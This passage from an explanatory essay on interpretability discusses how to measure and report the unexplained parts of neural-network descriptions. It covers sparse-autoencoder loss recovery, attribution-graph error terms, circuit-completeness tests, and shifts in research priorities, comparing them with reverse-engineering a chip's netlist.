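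The share of an effect recovered can mislead in much the same way as a share of the gates. Suppose a model has a loss, or average error, of 2.0, which rises to 10 if researchers delete the activity of one layer. If they replace that activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss is 2.4. The reconstruction has recovered 95% of the difference, but a loss of 2.4 may be typical of a much weaker model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this objection to the scores common at the time. Inserting one of the best autoencoders then available usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq also pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

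Attribution graphs make the unexplained part visible. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for the neurons of a language model, made of features that are easier to interpret. An attribution graph shows how these features affect each other and the model's answer on a single prompt. In an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.)

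To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model with error terms, which add the difference between its values and the original model's. If the features give a value of 7 where the original has 9, the error term is 2. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly, but it would also match if the features had given 3 and the error term were 6. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are right, and the size of the error terms is more informative.

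Error terms have no incoming connections in the graph. A researcher can see what an error term affects but not what produced it, so any explanation that leads back to one stops there. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. The graph shows what information an attention head moves from one word to another, but not why the head attends to the source word.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Their graph traces the three letters to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and it includes features that represent being inside an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. A reader who took the graph for the whole mechanism might wrongly conclude that the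 model barely uses "National".

The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. These experiments are better evidence than the exact match, because the error terms don't guarantee their results.

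The replacement model without its error terms is the nearest equivalent of the Python program for the phone, since both must produce outputs without help from the original system. This comparison is an inference. Matching the original on half of the prompts is a considerable achievement when the original is a language model, but nobody would accept a description of a chip with that level of agreement.

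### Looking for missing components

Error terms show that something is missing from a description of the whole model. For a neural circuit that performs one task, researchers can use the completeness test described earlier. The post *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* discusses a stricter version by Wang and colleagues, which uses this score:

incompleteness = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

F measures performance on the task, C is the neural circuit, M is the whole model and K is any set of components from the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing any such K from both C and M should affect them equally.

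In the earlier example of a backup head, the circuit contains head A but leaves out its backup, head B. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both perform perfectly. Without A, the circuit scores 0 but the model still scores 1, so the incompleteness is 1 and the researcher knows that something is missing. But a circuit with 30 components has about a billion possible choices of K, so researchers can try only a small share.

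*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines two interventions to find such components. Noising damages a component while the model processes a normal prompt, and denoising restores it while the model processes a corrupted one. The two give different results depending on how components work together.

| How A and B produce the output | Damage only A | Restore only A |
|---|---|---|
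| AND: both are necessary | The output fails | The output still fails |
| OR: either is enough | The output survives | The output recovers |
| ADDER: each contributes a part | The output gets worse | The output partly recovers |

A search that uses only noising can miss both A and B if either is enough for the task, and one that uses only denoising can miss them if both are necessary. Using both methods gives a more complete neural circuit for that task, but it doesn't show what the same components do in other tasks.

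### Is a complete account still the aim?

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says complete accounts have proven difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text look more promising. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though the team doesn't yet trust them as the main safeguard.

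Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites a more urgent need to inspect models' activity directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. A well-resourced team that had pursued a complete account for years now expects more benefit from partial answers, but its decision doesn't show that a complete account is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar choice a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

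Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is much more optimistic. Its working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If this holds for other networks, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the errors introduced by replacing them with learned features.

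The 99–100% figure still measures coverage, because it counts neurons that seem easy to interpret. In the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, even highly rated descriptions covered only about half of the text that activated the neurons they described. Those neurons came from an older language model, so the result doesn't refute Cammarata, but it shows why a description needs a separate test.

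*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also found that most neuron activity contributes little. Removing the weakest 92% of activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Leaving out these activations would greatly shorten any description of what the model does on a given text. By Bushnaq's reasoning, though, even a 2.9% rise could correspond to a substantial loss of ability.

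### What to report about the unlabelled parts

The cases suggest some requirements for describing what remains unlabelled, although none of these works sets a standard. A report on a chip should give the number of gates before and after simplification, and separate proven labels from groups, made by software or by hand, that are only plausible. For the phone's FPGA, the breakdown into 3,251 gates grouped by software, 1,319 grouped by hand and 926 unassigned is more useful than the statement that 83% were grouped. If the analyst removed overlapping labels, the report should show which ones.

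Readers also need to know what the unlabelled parts can affect. In a netlist, software can follow the wires from each unlabelled gate to everything it influences. Suppose 500 gates have no label. If they can affect only a status light, the account of the rest of the chip still holds, but if they control the multiplexer that chooses between a voter's button and a stored value, the account omits the logic that determines whether the machine uses the voter's input.

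Following connections is less useful in an ordinary neural network, where most components can affect most later ones. Researchers can instead replace the activity of the unlabelled parts with activity from another input and report how much worse the model performs. They should name the texts they used, because the result may not hold for other kinds of text, just as the phone's program is reliable only for the kinds of operation in the recordings. They should also list any prompts where error terms contribute nearly everything, even if the average contribution is small, because an unlabelled mechanism is most likely to be active on those prompts.
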